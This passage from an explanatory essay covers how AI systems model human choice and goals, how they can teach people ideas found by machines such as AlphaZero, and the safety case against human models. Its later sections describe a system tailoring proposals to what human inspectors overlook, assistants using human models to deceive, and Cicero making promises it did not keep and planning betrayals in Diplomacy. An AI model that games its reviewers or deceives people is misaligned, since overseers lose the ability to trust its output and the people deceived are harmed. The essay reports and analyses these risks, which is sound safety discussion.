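A shop that used such a model in place of customers could correctly predict that the word "treat" sells expensive jam, but misjudge how many customers a price rise would drive away. The mismatch is measured against a theory of human choice and earlier studies of shoppers, so errors in the theory could explain some of it. Even so, no single correction, such as adding noise to rational predictions, would fix errors that go in different directions. Training on people's recorded choices, as Centaur's developers did, is more promising where such records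 exist.

### Teaching people what a machine has found

A model of people also helps a machine explain its reasoning, because a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows and can do. Griffiths notes that Go experts have found some machine play alien because they could not identify a goal behind particular moves. A program may choose a move for a small advantage many turns later, without any intermediate aim that a person could name. A list of the millions of positions it examined would be accurate but would not help anyone understand the move.

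Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked in AlphaZero's network for directions in the internal numbers that corresponded to strategic ideas. They compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games to select ideas that were new to people. They also tested whether a learner could pick up each idea by checking whether a weaker version of the program improved after seeing a few example positions.

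Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than they had at first. The study, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The teachability test used a program as the pupil, so it showed that some learner could acquire an idea but not whether a particular person could. Grandmasters can also work out much of the reason for a move by themselves, while a beginner shown the same positions might learn nothing.

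The best move may not be the best advice for a weaker player. Suppose a move gives a 90% chance of winning if the pupil follows it up correctly and 20% if she doesn't, and she finds the follow-up 30% of the time. Her chance of winning is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. A quieter move that gives her a 60% chance whatever she does next is better for her, although a perfect player should reject it. In 2024, Karim Hamade and colleagues tested this idea with teams in which a strong program and a weaker, human-like one shared the moves. Teams did better with strong programs designed around the weaker partner than with a program that was stronger on its own. The weaker partners were versions of the program Maia, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with people.

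### Would a strong enough reasoner learn all this unaided?

Much of this evidence comes from weak systems. A very capable reasoner would still need a model of people, though a sceptic could argue that it would build one itself, working out human psychology as it might work out chemistry. This is plausible for prediction, because such a machine could read the psychological literature, notice its failures and run its own tests.

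A better reasoner would also need data, because reasoning can't supply a missing fact such as the person's habit in the meeting example. In the results on gambles, stronger models and longer reasoning moved the predictions towards ideal choice much faster than towards human choice. Those models are two years old, and a current one might do better if someone gave it feedback on its earlier errors. Without that feedback, it is easy to mistake an elegant theory of how people should choose for knowledge of how they actually choose.

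The objection fails more clearly for goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who can predict a person's behavior perfectly, so extra intelligence can't determine which of the goals that fit the behavior the person actually has. A machine trained on human writing has an advantage, since its training data includes many remarks such as "I didn't mean to do that". It can use them to tell wishes from mistakes, but only if its training leads it to treat them as evidence about what people want. Treating them that way is a normative assumption too, even if no programmer wrote it down.

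### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant warn that knowledge of people can also make a powerful system more dangerous. They imagine a system that designs a city's transport network, with human inspectors reviewing its proposals before construction. If the system has information about transport but little about people, a proposal that looks good is probably good, but if it also has information about what inspectors like and overlook, the proposal may look good because the system has fitted it to them. They compare this to a pupil studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

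Suppose 20% of proposals are good, and the inspectors accept all the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 71% of accepted proposals are good. If the system's knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad proposals they accept to 50%, only 33% of accepted proposals are good, even though the inspectors are no less careful than before.

Manipulation is the more direct danger. Critch and Krueger call models of human thought "dual use". In one of their examples, an assistant realises that his employer has skipped the last line of a long email, which contained an offer she would want, and reminds her to read it. Someone who wanted to cheat her could use the same knowledge to hide an unfavourable clause in the last line. Inspecting a machine's internals might reveal whether it was reasoning about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it was doing so to help or to deceive them.

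Cicero provides some evidence for this worry. Meta had tried to make it honest, but in 2024 Peter Park and colleagues documented games in which it made promises it didn't keep and planned a betrayal with one player while reassuring another. Diplomacy rewards such behaviour, so this doesn't show that every model of people leads to deceit. The persuasion experiments described earlier are a reason for concern outside games, since machines already change people's minds better than skilled humans do.

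Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of a system's goal, a system that knew only about puzzles would solve them badly, while one with a detailed account of human wishes could work against those wishes. They want more research on systems that don't model people, but they admit that human models are hard to avoid. A useful result is hard to define without referring to what people want, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. A machine that learns from its supervisors' approval also learns about the supervisors.

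The proposal to build machines without models of people is most practical where a checker can replace human approval. For example, a program that searches for Lean proofs doesn't need to model what its users find convincing. The proposal is least practical for teaching, care or negotiation, because those jobs require predicting people. It is also too late to apply it to today's language models, which have already learned a great deal about people from human writing.

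The transport system falls in between. It has to predict whether passengers will walk ten minutes to a station, but it doesn't need a record of the inspectors' past decisions. Withholding that record would reduce the danger but not remove it, because some of what the system learns about passengers will also apply to inspectors. The city could also build one line first and measure journey times, which would be much harder for a persuasive proposal to influence.
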